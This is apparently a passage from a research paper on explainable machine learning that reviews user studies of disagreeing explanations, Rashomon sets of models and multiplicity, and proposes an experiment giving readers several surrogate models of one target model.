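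People who work with explanations already encounter disagreement. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists, then compared six explanation methods on eight predictive models and four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. They also ran an online study asking data scientists how they resolve such conflicts. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of text summarisation, cites the 2022 paper's finding that experts resort to arbitrary heuristics. If so, giving readers a set of explanations without guidance may just move the arbitrary choice from the extractor to the reader.

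Kathirgamanathan and colleagues built an interface to make disagreement between explanations easier to examine. It shows the rules of a random forest beside three sets of importance scores for the same forest, including scores from LIME and SHAP. Three specialists found it useful for identifying influential variables and avoiding too much trust in predictions. The one without a background in explanation methods had more trouble connecting the rules to the scores. The study had only three participants and no comparison group, so it cannot establish whether seeing several explanations improves understanding.

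For a larger experiment in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained 92 readable additive models of bicycle rentals, all with an R² of at least 0.83. Online, 108 people with management experience rated a series of these models for helpfulness. An algorithm then gave 53 of them a model that suited their ratings, and the other 55 received a random one. Everyone used their assigned model to write five insights for a manager.

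The personalised group ended up with 44 different models, which Rosenberger and colleagues take as evidence that one model does not suit everyone. That count is weak evidence, since 53 random draws from 92 models would give about 40 different ones. The ratings are more convincing, because many people consistently liked or disliked particular settings. But choosing by preference did not lead to better insights. The average score was 1.82 out of 6 with a personalised model and 1.88 with a random one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

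*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) comes closer to showing a whole set at once, although its participants saw alternative data analyses instead of explanations of a model. In their comments, seven people said they became less certain, five relied on the median result and four looked for the one correct analysis. One chose the analysis that best matched their beliefs. Two thirds preferred the interface with alternatives, but participants also reported more mental effort when using it. Readers may therefore, on their own, reduce a set to an average, a typical member or a favourite, and two readers of the same set can form different accounts.

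A range may be easier to use than a list of alternatives. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations of what would have to change for a different decision. Only explanations that gave a range of values, rather than a single value, led people to rely on the system significantly more than people who got no explanation. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid important variables. Greater reliance does not show that people understood the system better.

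Explaining why alternatives exist is also difficult. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), which concerns equally good models that make different predictions, notes that people without machine learning experience find the idea hard to grasp. They still had strong preferences about how developers should handle it.

None of these studies gave readers several surrogates from repeated runs on one target model. An experiment could give one group a single surrogate, another the average and a third the full set, and ask everyone to predict the target model's outputs. The test should include inputs where the surrogates disagree. In the loan example, someone who has read only the income rule will confidently expect approval for an applicant with a high income and low savings, while someone who has read both rules may not know the answer but has a reason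 to check.
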